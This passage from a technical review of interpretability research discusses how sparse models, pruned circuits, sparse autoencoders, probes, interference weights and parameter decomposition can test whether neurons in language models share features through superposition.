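On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori compared them with the full models and found that several worked differently.

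One test used a nonsense task that no model had learned. The correct next word was "when" after a prompt with a female name, such as "when rita went to the woods,", and "is" after a prompt with a male name. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, even though the model itself never gives these answers. The task was harder than the ordinary pronoun task, which took about 10 nodes.

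Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended mainly to the name when the model predicted the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the words, which worked only because the remaining nodes responded almost only to names. Another node was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names in the circuit. A third node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

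Pruned circuits can also generalize differently from the full model. In the task with two names, Drori pruned only on prompts in which the names had opposite genders. A circuit can succeed on these prompts by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On such prompts, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it must mostly match the first name. Drori ran the pruning from 100 different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a low loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, because they contained only the rule about the second name.

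### How pruning can create a circuit

Pruning searches through many possible circuits. There are about 2²⁹¹ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000. The nonsense task uses only ten names, each of which needs one of two answers. Many of the choices have the same effect, but the search still has much more freedom than the task requires. Drori cites earlier work in which similar pruning made image networks with random weights perform well. Those networks had learned nothing, so the solution must have come from the choice of what to remove.

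Pruning a node's inputs can also change what the node represents. Suppose a node computes N − F, where N is 1 for any name and F is 1 only for female names. The node is 1 for male names and 0 for female ones. If pruning sets N to zero, the node becomes 0 for male names and −1 for female ones, the same kind of change that Drori observed. Later nodes can still tell the genders apart, so the task loss may stay low.

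Pruning can hide superposition because it removes the inputs that a node receives from unrelated functions. A node that serves ten functions in the full model can seem to serve only one in the circuit.

Layer normalization makes small circuits look more complete than they are. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.2 to the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 10, and the residual stream vector has length 50. Normalization rescales the vector to a fixed length, so the prediction depends on the ratio 10/50, or 0.2. If pruning keeps five of the nodes and shrinks the vector to length 5, the ratio is 1/5, still 0.2, so a tenth of the nodes produces the same prediction.

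Drori tested this by using the full model's saved normalization factors in the pruned model. The circuits became much larger at the same loss. They generalized better to same-gender prompts in a model with 3,072 coordinates, but worse in one with 1,024. Normalization therefore explains only part of the problem.

Ablated nodes can also cancel each other. Suppose that three nodes add to the score for the right answer, with K adding 2, A adding 3 and B subtracting 3:

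| Nodes left intact | Score |
|---|---|
| K, A and B | 2 |
| K | 2 |
| A and B | 0 |
| None | 0 |
| K and A | 5 |
| K and B | −1 |

The circuit containing only K has a faithfulness of exactly 1, and ablating it alone removes the whole behaviour, so it passes both tests that Arora and colleagues use. But A and B are also important, because removing either one alone changes the score more than removing K does. They look unimportant only because the test removes them together.

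Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and that these results provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. The results also don't apply directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who replaced ablated activations with their averages. Drori replaced them with zero because this gave smaller circuits (about 10 nodes for the simple pronoun task, compared with about 100 using averages), but later thought averages might have given more faithful ones. One question Drori leaves for future work is whether weight-sparse models still have smaller circuits under a better pruning method.

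### Random and adversarial ablations

A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition suggested a stricter test. Researchers would ablate random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or let an adversary choose the most damaging subset, instead of ablating all of those nodes at once. In the example with three nodes, removing only B would raise the score to 5 and show that the circuit is incomplete.

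*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds this test into a method for splitting a model's weight matrices into simple parts, each of which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. For every token, a second network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1, and the test multiplies the part by some number between g and 1. A part with g = 1 therefore stays intact, and one with g = 0 can be removed completely, partly or not at all. The model's predictions should stay almost the same for every combination of these multipliers. There are too many combinations to check them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues try random ones and also use gradient ascent to search for ones that disrupt the predictions.

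The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says that the adversarial search seemed important for finding the parts a prediction really depends on, and that this casts doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which don't use an adversary.

Their own decomposition holds up only against a weak adversary. They measured the change in predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.8 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160.

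However, Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every adversary. Suppose 1,000 unneeded parts each raise or lower the score by 0.01 at random. If all of them stay in the model, their effects mostly cancel, and the total change is typically about 0.3 in either direction. An adversary that removes the 500 or so positive ones leaves a total of about −5, which could reverse the answer even if the circuit is right. Superposition produces this kind of small interference, so an unrestricted adversary would make correct circuits fail in the models where superposition is strongest. Their evaluation therefore makes the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of text, so that it can't exploit the noise on each input separately.

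### Two hundred neurons in an ordinary model

Arora and colleagues found small circuits by scoring every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B separately and keeping those with the highest scores. They did not train a special model or search for the best set of nodes.

The scores come from 300 pairs of sentences for each of four templates. The sentences in a pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars". If a neuron's activation is v on the original sentence and v′ on the altered one, its score is

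(v − v′) · ∂m/∂v,

where m is the gap between the model's outputs for the right and the wrong verb. The derivative ∂m/∂v measures how fast m changes with the neuron's activation.

In a deep network, the derivative at a single point can be misleading. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over several steps between v′ and v, ten in this case. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which needs only one gradient calculation. RelP treats the attention patterns, the normalization factors and the multiplier inside the activation function as constants, so the effects of most operations add up. Where the network multiplies two activations, RelP gives half the credit to each. If the activations are 3 and 4, for example, each would otherwise get credit for the whole product, 12. The final tests use the original model, without these simplifications.

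With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect results on 40 held-out pairs per template. That is about one in 2,300 of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. There may be fewer distinct neurons, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately for each token position.

Arora and colleagues suggest that circuits built from the MLP layers' outputs were about 100 times larger because those outputs have no privileged basis. The down-projection matrix turns each neuron's activation into a vector with 4,096 coordinates. If the vector's length is spread evenly across those coordinates, keeping 1% of them preserves only 1% of its squared length. A circuit may therefore need thousands of output coordinates to capture the effect of one neuron.

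The factor of 100 shows mainly that the output coordinates are a poor choice of unit. Comparing neurons with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is more informative. SAE circuits were somewhat smaller than neuron circuits with integrated gradients, but the difference disappeared with RelP. The count also favored the SAE circuits, because everything the SAE failed to reconstruct in a layer could enter the circuit as a single node.

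The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections, roughly 100 per neuron, to reach 80% faithfulness. Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit has nine connections among 12 nodes. So a few hundred neurons in the dense model can be enough for a task without each having a simple role.

Scoring neurons one by one makes cancellation less of a problem than in Drori's pruning. In the three-node example, A would have the highest score and be added to the circuit first. But the small effects of thousands of neurons could still cancel when the test replaces all of those neurons with their averages. The commenter on Drori's post suspected something similar in recent work on neurons, but hadn't checked. The held-out sentences also follow the same templates as the training sentences, so testing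 on them can't reveal the kind of failure Drori found on same-gender prompts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied how the chat version of the model answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high scores. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

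Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the group for the general idea of a state didn't change the top answer.

Changing just one neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions in the dataset. So a single neuron in an ordinary model can control a recognizable step of reasoning.

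But the experiment doesn't show that this is all the neuron does, and some of the descriptions suggest other uses. A neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Each neuron is also listed with a plus or minus sign, because its strong positive and strong negative activations can have different descriptions. If the two signs stand for unrelated things, the neuron serves at least two features. The 23 neurons were also picked by hand and are only 9% of the high-scoring ones.

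### The case for neurons over learned dictionaries

The best argument for studying neurons is that they are part of the model. An SAE only approximates a layer's activations, and what it leaves out may matter. Arora and colleagues add that SAEs can split one feature into several units or leave gaps in a feature that other units fill, and that fitting SAEs takes extra computation when researchers want to follow a model through training. They also note that recent work on circuits had not used MLP activations as a baseline, so nobody knew how much SAEs improved on neurons. They conclude that researchers should first learn all they can from the neuron basis, at least until more is known about what features look like.

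*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives another reason to be cautious about dictionaries. A cross-layer transcoder replaces MLP layers with sparse units that can each write to several later layers. In a toy model whose true circuits were known, such transcoders turned multi-step computations into sums of one-step computations, while their outputs still matched the model's. If this happened with the question about Dallas, the explanation could connect Dallas directly to Austin and leave out Texas.

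These are good reasons to prefer neurons as a starting point, but they concern errors in the dictionaries. Features could still share neurons even if the neurons' activations were recorded perfectly. Similar circuit sizes don't rule this out either, since an SAE's units may themselves mix features.

### Many small circuits on the same neurons

Leo Gao acknowledges the missing assumption in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, writing that sparse weights imply sparse circuits if one treats the neurons and residual stream coordinates as the features. Finding a small circuit doesn't show that this assumption holds, because a network whose features share neurons can have equally small circuits.

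The nine-neuron network that computes twelve ANDs shows for computation what the four-neuron code showed for stored features. Suppose each AND is a separate task, tested only with inputs from its own pair. The three neurons on its row, column or diagonal are a perfect circuit for that task. Even random and adversarial ablations of the other six neurons change nothing, because those neurons are inactive on the task. All twelve tasks have such a circuit, although every neuron belongs to four circuits.

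In larger layers, a circuit can use a much smaller fraction of the neurons. In the code that assigns four of 8,192 neurons to each of 4,194,304 features, a circuit for one feature uses about one neuron in 2,000. That is close to the fraction that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement, but each neuron in this code belongs to 2,048 circuits.

Small circuits may even be necessary for computation in superposition. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, describe a way to fit many small networks into one large one. Each neuron of a small network gets several neurons in the large network, and neurons from two different small networks never share more than one. If each small network has d neurons per layer, the large one has D, and at most z small networks are active at once, the number that fit is roughly

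D² / (z² d²),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Without sharing, only D/d would fit.

The construction works only if each small network uses a small fraction of the large network's neurons. Any neuron that passes on a circuit's signal also passes on interference from the other circuits that share it, and this interference would build up from layer to layer if every circuit used most of the neurons. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors expects nearly any network that computes in superposition over several layers to have this property. Small circuits are therefore expected with either dedicated neurons or superposition, and finding a small circuit is weak evidence for either.

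### Comparing circuits across tasks

A more informative test would be to ablate one task's circuit and check whether other tasks break. With twelve dedicated neurons, ablating one task's neuron breaks only that task. In the nine-neuron network, ablating the first row's circuit (neurons 1, 2 and 3) breaks ten of the twelve tasks, leaving only the other two rows working. The nine columns and diagonals fail because each loses one neuron, which reduces its sum from 3 to 2, below the threshold of 2.5.

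Researchers could ablate each task's circuit in turn and measure the damage to every task. If each neuron served only one task, ablating a circuit would damage almost nothing but its own task. Damage to other tasks would show that circuits share neurons, but not necessarily that they use superposition, because two tasks can depend on the same intermediate result. For instance, subject-verb agreement and the choice between "it" and "they" may both use a neuron for plural nouns. Researchers would therefore have to count each such intermediate result once, as a separate function. If the functions that can be read out separately then outnumbered the neurons that compute them, the layer would be computing in superposition.

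Testing on inputs that combine several tasks would provide a further check, because the nine-neuron network outputs false ANDs only when too many of its inputs are active.

Comparing circuits from only a few tasks can't show that neurons are dedicated to single functions. Suppose that Llama 3.1 8B had a million functions, each using 200 of its neurons chosen at random. The average neuron would then serve about 436 functions. But if researchers studied the circuits for only 100 of these functions, about 96% of the neurons in any one circuit would appear in none of the other 99, so they would look dedicated despite being heavily shared. Even without any overlap, it would take about 2,300 circuits of this size to include every neuron once.

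Studying one neuron across all kinds of text avoids having to choose tasks in advance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* does this for a neuron in Drori's sparse model that fires on verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". The neuron has 86 nonzero input weights. Among the 20 with the largest effects, some raise the activation on verbs of speech and some lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed". Others affect it at punctuation marks, and one affects it at the word "as". Most of these weights could serve a single function, since distinguishing "said" from "thought" makes the detector more precise. The weight for "as" is harder to explain that way, and a circuit for a dialogue task might leave it out.

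### How many functions real models have

Parameter decomposition counts functions over all the text a model sees, without predefined tasks. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, Bushnaq and colleagues found 9,972 parts in use, about 205 of them at each token. The 24 matrices they decomposed have room for up to 18,432 parts without their directions having to overlap. Each layer also had fewer parts than its own limit, although single matrices could still exceed theirs. This is some evidence that the model doesn't compute many more functions than it has dimensions.

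The count could be too low. When the researchers kept only the parts marked as important for each token, the model predicted text no better than it had after about 12% of its training, so the parts they found may leave out many rarer functions. One part can also contain several functions. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a hand-built network that fits 64 circuits into layers of 21 neurons, with only one circuit active at a time. Groups of eight circuits start from or end at the same neurons, and the sum of each group is still a single simple part. A decomposition that only minimized the number of active parts would not favor separating these circuits. It could find eight parts in a layer of 21 neurons, and the layer would then appear to have more neurons than it needs. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on frequently active parts to encourage such groups to split.

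In practice, real models may also share neurons less heavily than the theory allows. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the construction from *Circuits in Superposition 2* with hand-written weights. Each small circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector in each of six layers and needs four neurons per layer. A network with 1,000 neurons per layer can hold 250 such circuits without sharing neurons. Fitting in about 500 was already difficult, because with more, errors grew out of control within a few layers. The formula gives 62,500 circuits before dividing by z² and allowing for the factors it omits.

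The same post suggests that models may need fewer separate functions than their knowledge implies. For example, a model can use the same neurons for every question whose answer is "Paris", such as where the Eiffel Tower is or what the capital of France is. Those neurons would take part in many tasks but perform one function. In early decompositions of models such as GPT-2 Small, Bushnaq rarely saw the number of simple parts exceed the number of neurons in a layer. He expects much wider models to have more circuits per neuron, but doubts that any current model comes close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight.

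## Tests for superposition that remains

Small circuits occur with or without shared neurons, so researchers need tests that distinguish the two cases. The nine-neuron code is a good trial for such tests because the right answer is known. It stores twelve features in nine neurons, with three neurons per feature and four features per neuron. A useful test should detect superposition in this layer but not in a layer of nine neurons that each hold one feature.

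### Looking at neurons one at a time

Suppose the twelve features are equally common and occur one at a time. Neuron 1 fires for four unrelated features. If a language model describes the neuron by only one of them, the description matches a quarter of the examples on which the neuron fires and correctly excludes those on which it is silent. With equal numbers of active and silent examples, the description is 62.5% accurate, far below the accuracy for a neuron dedicated to one feature. But a description that lists all four features would be 100% accurate, so this test works only if each description is limited to one concept.

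The test can also miss that several features share a neuron if they drive it with unequal strength. Suppose one feature drives a neuron ten times as strongly as each of three others. If the test draws active examples in proportion to activation, as it did for the Sparse Transformer, 10 of every 13 come from the strong feature. A description of that feature alone then scores 88%, about the same as the Sparse Transformer's average of 87%. Drawing active examples regardless of strength would lower the score back to 62.5%.

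*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) used texts with known labels, such as four news topics, instead of written descriptions. For each label, the researchers took the 50 coordinates of a layer's hidden state with the highest average activation, then measured the share of these coordinates that was common to all the labels. For the news topics, this was about 30% in the language model Gemma-2-2B and about 10% in an SAE with 16,000 units. The nine-neuron code would score 0 on this measure, the same as a layer of dedicated neurons, because no neuron belongs to all twelve codewords.

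Their second score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the distribution of a neuron's activations differs between labels. Both SAEs they tested scored higher than the original model on all five datasets. But for a neuron that is either on or off, with twelve labels, the formula gives 0.43 if the neuron fires for two labels, 0.51 if it fires for four and 0.53 if it fires for six. The score rises as the neuron fires for more labels, up to half of them, except that a special rule gives a score of 1 to any neuron that fires for only one. The score measures how well a neuron separates groups of labels, not whether it has a single meaning.

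### Counting features with a dictionary

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a count that needs no labels. They train an SAE on a layer's activations and work out each unit's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Dividing F by the number of neurons N gives their measure of superposition, ψ. If an SAE finds the nine-neuron code's twelve features, and all are equally common and equally strong, every share is 1/12. The entropy is then ln 12, so F = 12 and ψ = 12/9, or about 1.33. Any value above 1 counts as superposition, so the test detects superposition in this code.

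However, the result depends on how evenly the features occur. If their shares are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/12, F falls to about 8.5 and ψ to 0.94. The codewords haven't changed, and each neuron still serves four features. A value below 1 therefore doesn't rule out superposition, especially in language, where many features are rare.

ψ also depends on the choice of SAE. F can't exceed the number of units in the SAE, so an SAE with 8,192 units could never give a ψ above 1 for the 8,192 neurons of a Sparse Transformer layer. The SAE has to read the neurons' activations, because if it reads the layer's output in the 256-dimensional stream instead, ψ could reach 32 even if every neuron had its own feature.

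Bereska and colleagues validated the count on 100 toy models that stored up to 20 features in 5 dimensions. Counts from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with counts from the models' weights. In another network, with 64 hidden neurons, the count levelled off as the SAE grew, provided the penalty on activations was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the count kept growing because the SAE split features into finer pieces. They therefore recommend comparing counts made with the same settings rather than relying on absolute numbers. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, but a figure caption gives about 10,000.

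They also used the count to test an idea from *Toy Models of Superposition*, that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. If so, training a network to resist such inputs should reduce superposition. This training raised the effective number of features in image classifiers with two classes, up to double the original number, but lowered it by up to 60% in those with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features, and narrow ones to lose them. Measuring a model's robustness therefore can't replace a direct test of superposition.

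### Scores that hardly depend on training

A dictionary can pass the usual tests without finding the model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones. The entropy-based count can underestimate superposition because the dictionary misses rare features and the count gives little weight to those it finds.

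They then trained SAEs on a layer of Gemma-2-2B and, as a control, forced each unit's output direction to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The trained SAEs did hardly better than these controls:

| | Fully trained | Kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
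| Editing facts by changing units | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The controls are only partly random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change, so a direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The rest of the SAE also trains as usual. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the output directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. Shi and colleagues cite another editing test, on a known circuit in GPT-2 small, in which SAEs with frozen directions did much worse than trained ones. Some scores therefore depend on what the SAE learned, but researchers need the control to find out which.

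### What a random network makes readable

A linear probe tests for a property chosen in advance by fitting a weighted sum of activations that predicts it. Probes for all twelve features would succeed on the nine-neuron code. But the number of properties that probes can detect may exceed the number of features. If nine neurons each represent one feature and fire one at a time, a probe can also detect "neuron 1 or neuron 4". Probes can detect 510 properties of this kind, one for each group of one to eight neurons.

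Untrained networks are an even stronger reason for caution. Hänni and colleagues proved that a one-layer network with random weights makes the ANDs of all pairs of its inputs readable, as long as few inputs are active and the layer is wide enough. If the weights are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and all biases are zero, one can read the AND of inputs a and b by flipping the sign of each neuron's activation where its weights from a and b have opposite signs, then averaging over all neurons.

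When only a is active, the positive and negative terms cancel on average, because the sign of a neuron's weight from b has no effect on its activation. When both are active, neurons whose two weights agree in sign fire more strongly, and the average is about 0.23. With 5,000 neurons, the random error is about 0.01, so a threshold near 0.12 reads all 499,500 pairwise ANDs of 1,000 inputs correctly when two inputs are active. The network is untrained, and no later layer uses any of these ANDs. So a successful probe doesn't show that a trained model has learned to compute a function or that it uses the result.

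The natural control is to fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the model. For a sparse model, the copy needs the same TopK rule or the same number of nonzero weights, because random sparse connections can also make ANDs readable, as in the all-pairs layer.

Some results easily pass a control of this kind. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer trained on chess moves. SAEs scored up to 0.48 on the trained model and 0.11 on an untrained one, on a measure of how well single SAE units detect properties of the board. This is good evidence that training put board information into the activations. To show that the model uses this information, researchers have to change it and check whether the model's output changes.

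### Changing activations

The simplest change is to set every activation below some threshold to zero. In the SoLU models, where weak activations seemed to carry a second set of features, this should damage predictions mainly on inputs without a strong feature. In a TopK model, researchers could lower K after training and record which predictions get worse. They would have to compare the damage with the effect of removing random activations of the same total strength, since removing almost any activations does some harm.

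This test misses the nine-neuron code. When one feature is present, its three neurons all fire at strength 1 and the others don't fire, so there are no weak activations to remove. The test would probably also miss the fourth-power network's code, because its codewords consist of the network's strongest activations.

Changing several neurons together reveals more. In the fourth-power network, moving activations from one codeword to another changed which feature the network's output indicated. In the nine-neuron code, if neurons 1, 2 and 3 are active, moving the activity of 2 and 3 to neurons 4 and 7 changes the indicated feature from the first row to the first column. Neuron 1 stays active, but the feature it helps indicate depends on which other neurons are active, whereas a dedicated neuron would indicate the same feature in every combination. Activating neuron 1 alone brings no reader to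 its threshold.

The hard part is finding the right groups of neurons. In the nine-neuron code, any two neurons belong to exactly one common codeword. If features are equally common and occur one at a time, all 36 pairs of neurons therefore fire together equally often, on one input in twelve. This means pairwise correlations can't show which neurons form a codeword, and neither can principal component analysis, which uses only those correlations. Checking groups of three does reveal the code, because only 12 of the 84 possible groups ever fire together.

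Something similar seems to occur in real language models. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gurnee and colleagues, who limited probes to a few neurons in the Pythia models. The summed activations of three neurons almost perfectly separated one compound word from other combinations of tokens, although each neuron also responded to unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, but they didn't try to show that the layer had more features than neurons. Each neuron might instead detect a simpler property of the word, just as a "red" neuron and a "cat" neuron together identify a red cat.

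Interventions on groups of neurons are ambiguous in the same way. If a later neuron responds only when "red" and "cat" are both present, activating the "red" and "cat" neurons together has an effect that neither has alone, even if each neuron represents only one feature. Activating random groups of the same size at the same strength would be a useful control. Researchers would also have to check whether the same neuron has unrelated effects in different groups, as neuron 1 does.

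### Interference weights

Superposition also leaves traces in the connections between features. If one feature writes to the residual stream and another reads from it, the inner product of the two directions gives the strength of their direct connection, called a virtual weight. When directions overlap, some features become connected even though the connection is useless or harmful. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these connections interference weights.

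The nine-neuron code has many unwanted virtual weights that aren't zero. Connecting each of the twelve features to each of the twelve readers gives 144 virtual weights. The 12 wanted ones have strength 3, the 108 between features that share a neuron have strength 1, and the 24 between features that share no neuron (parallel lines) are zero. In a layer of nine dedicated neurons, all the unwanted weights would be zero. This test identifies the code immediately, but only because we know the features and their readers.

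Olah and colleagues trained a toy model to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and recover them, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. The only useful virtual weights are the 100 that connect a feature to its own output, and the rest are interference. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. Training a model twice can therefore help to distinguish useful weights from interference.

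Size alone may not be enough to separate useful weights from interference weights. In a second toy model, 128 features shared 16 dimensions and the network had to imitate a random pattern of connections between the features. The two kinds of weights then overlapped in size. The most direct test is to remove a weight and measure the change in loss, but doing this for every weight is impractical in a large model. Olah and colleagues tried substitutes that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect, and found them more promising for keeping the most important weights than for finding every useful one. They call all their conclusions preliminary and ask readers to give them low confidence.

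The 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the idea to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and calculated all 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and predicted tokens. They then measured effectiveness, an estimate of how much the model's predictions change without a weight, and helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises without it. A weight counts as interference if it is either ineffective or unhelpful.

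Most virtual weights mattered very little. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. The harmful connection from "IN" to "utions" was large, but it was about a thousand times less effective than that token's most effective connections.

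The remaining weights still didn't form a simple description of the model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. About 2.4% of the weights provided 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million of the 331 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers suspect that better features would help more than better ways of removing interference. Some of their transcoder's features were still polysemantic.

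In a TopK model, researchers could use the neurons themselves as the features. Two neighbouring layers of the Sparse Transformer have about 67 million virtual weights between their neurons, fewer than the follow-up measured. But measuring these weights wouldn't show whether functions share neurons within a layer, because the narrow residual stream causes interference between layers even if every neuron has one meaning.

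### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition looks in the weights for shared neurons. It splits the weights into parts that must add up to the original, and it aims to use as few parts as possible for each input. Shi and colleagues report that the first version, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, including some with features in superposition.

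*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the method easier to scale by using rank-one parts and testing them with random partial removals. Each part reads one direction and writes one direction, so mechanisms that span several layers require a further step to group the parts. The 2026 version from Bushnaq and colleagues added adversarial removals and a way to group the parts, although they found most parts interpretable without grouping.

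The nine-neuron network that computes twelve ANDs shows why this could work. Splitting its input weights by neuron gives nine parts. When both inputs to one AND are active, the network needs three of these parts, one for each neuron in that AND's codeword. Splitting the weights by AND gives twelve parts, each of which reads one AND's two inputs and writes to all three of its neurons. The network then needs only one part for the same input. The method favors the second split because it uses fewer parts per input, and finding twelve parts for nine neurons reveals the superposition. The twelve can't merge into fewer rank-one parts, because they all differ in both what they read and what they write.

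The number of parts also seems less arbitrary than the number of units in a dictionary. Shi and colleagues report that when Bushnaq's team varied the number of available parts from half to four times that in their main run, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. But the number of transcoder units in use kept growing with the size of the transcoder.

Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some parts still seemed to do two unrelated things, depending on whether the input pointed along the part's reading direction or against it. Olah and colleagues show how this can happen in a network that has to double two features stored as opposite directions in one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature's doubling had its own part with a weight of 2, the parts would add up to 4 instead of 2. The assumption that separate mechanisms add up to the network's weights can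 therefore fail when features are in superposition. Checking each part's positive and negative inputs separately would catch this case, but Olah and colleagues think more complicated sharing is possible in higher dimensions.

### Comparing the tests

| Test | Result on the nine-neuron code | What it can miss | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron descriptions | Caught if a description may name only one concept | Weakly active features, codes that combine meaningful neurons | Untrained model, examples from all activation strengths |
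| Effective number of features | Caught if features are equally common (12 on 9), missed if they are very unequal (8.5 on 9) | Rare features | Several SAE sizes, SAEs with frozen directions |
| Linear probes | All twelve features readable, but this doesn't show sharing by itself | Whether the model uses what the probe reads | Untrained model with the same sparsity |
| Removing weak activations | Missed | Codes made of strong activations | Removing random activations of equal total strength |
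| Changing groups of neurons | Caught if the groups include the codewords | Groups that nobody tries | Random groups of equal size and strength |
| Interference weights | Caught, with 108 unwanted connections | Features that are not yet known | A second training run, effect on the loss |
| Parameter decomposition | Caught, with 12 parts on 9 neurons | Rare functions, functions merged in one part | Random and adversarial removal, more available parts |

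The tests that detect the remaining superposition most clearly need either the features or a way to find groups of neurons. Less demanding tests are still useful for finding candidates, which researchers can then check with interventions.

### A test sequence for a sparse language model

For a model such as the Sparse Transformer, whose MLP layers have about 21 million weights, the following sequence seems feasible.

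1. **Try the tests on a known case.** Researchers could retrain the fourth-power network with a TopK rule or a limit on weights and check whether it still shares neurons. If it does, the later steps should detect the sharing. An untrained copy of the language model serves as the negative control.

2. **Describe neurons over their whole range.** Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina did part of this for the Sparse Transformer, with 100 neurons and mostly strong activations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tested descriptions of single weights in two weight-sparse models across all kinds of text. A score that is much lower for weak activations would point to neurons worth a closer look.

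3. **List groups of neurons that fire together.** TopK makes this cheap, because eight active neurons contain only 56 groups of three. The average neuron fires on one token in 1,024, so if neurons fired independently, a given group of three would be expected to fire together about 0.01 times in ten million tokens. A group that does so even ten times stands out, although its neurons may just represent related concepts. In a weight-sparse model, researchers could look for inputs that connect to several of the same neurons, as Adler and colleagues did in their small networks.

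4. **Fit dictionaries wider than the layer.** They should read the neurons' activations, and researchers should train several from different random starts. Units that combine the same few neurons in every dictionary are candidates for codewords. The SAE and transcoder that Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained on the Sparse Transformer were only as wide as the layer itself. Since both failed to recover even the known neurons accurately, a dictionary that finds no codewords would be weak evidence that there are none.

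5. **Swap the activations of candidate groups.** If a neuron has unrelated effects in different groups, and random groups don't behave in the same way, the model reads those neurons in combination. The codeword swap in the fourth-power network is the model for this step. In sparse language models, researchers have ablated the circuits for particular tasks, which shows that a group matters but not whether its neurons mean something else in other groups.

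6. **Decompose the layer's weights and count the parts.** Bushnaq and colleagues did this for a dense model with about 28 million weights outside its embeddings, so the Sparse Transformer is within reach. If the parts that perform separate functions outnumber the neurons in use, and the interventions in the previous step confirm that the model reads them separately, the layer computes in superposition.

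Researchers have therefore done much of the second step on sparse language models, along with simpler versions of the fourth and fifth. The full swap test has a worked example in a toy network, and the decomposition has one in a dense language model.
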